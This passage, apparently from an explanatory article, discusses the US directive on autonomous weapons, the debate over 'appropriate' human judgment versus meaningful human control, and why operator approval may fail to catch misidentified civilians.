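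US officials defend the word "appropriate", arguing that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and its use. Human Rights Watch, a leading critic, considers the policy inadequate and wants a treaty prohibiting weapons without meaningful human control. Even a careful, well-informed commander who makes a judgment before a mission can't take account of a person who walks into the area an hour later. Requiring approval for every target would not solve this problem if the operator had only a few seconds, one grainy image and a list of targets waiting.

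The directive also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. This keeps the duty with people, but an operator could be blamed for a targeting error they had no realistic way to detect. The safeguards that help other robots are also weaker here. A taxi can override a mistaken approval if it detects a pedestrian in its path, but when a weapon has misidentified a civilian as a fighter, detecting a person does not reveal the error. The operator's approval will then appear to confirm the identification.
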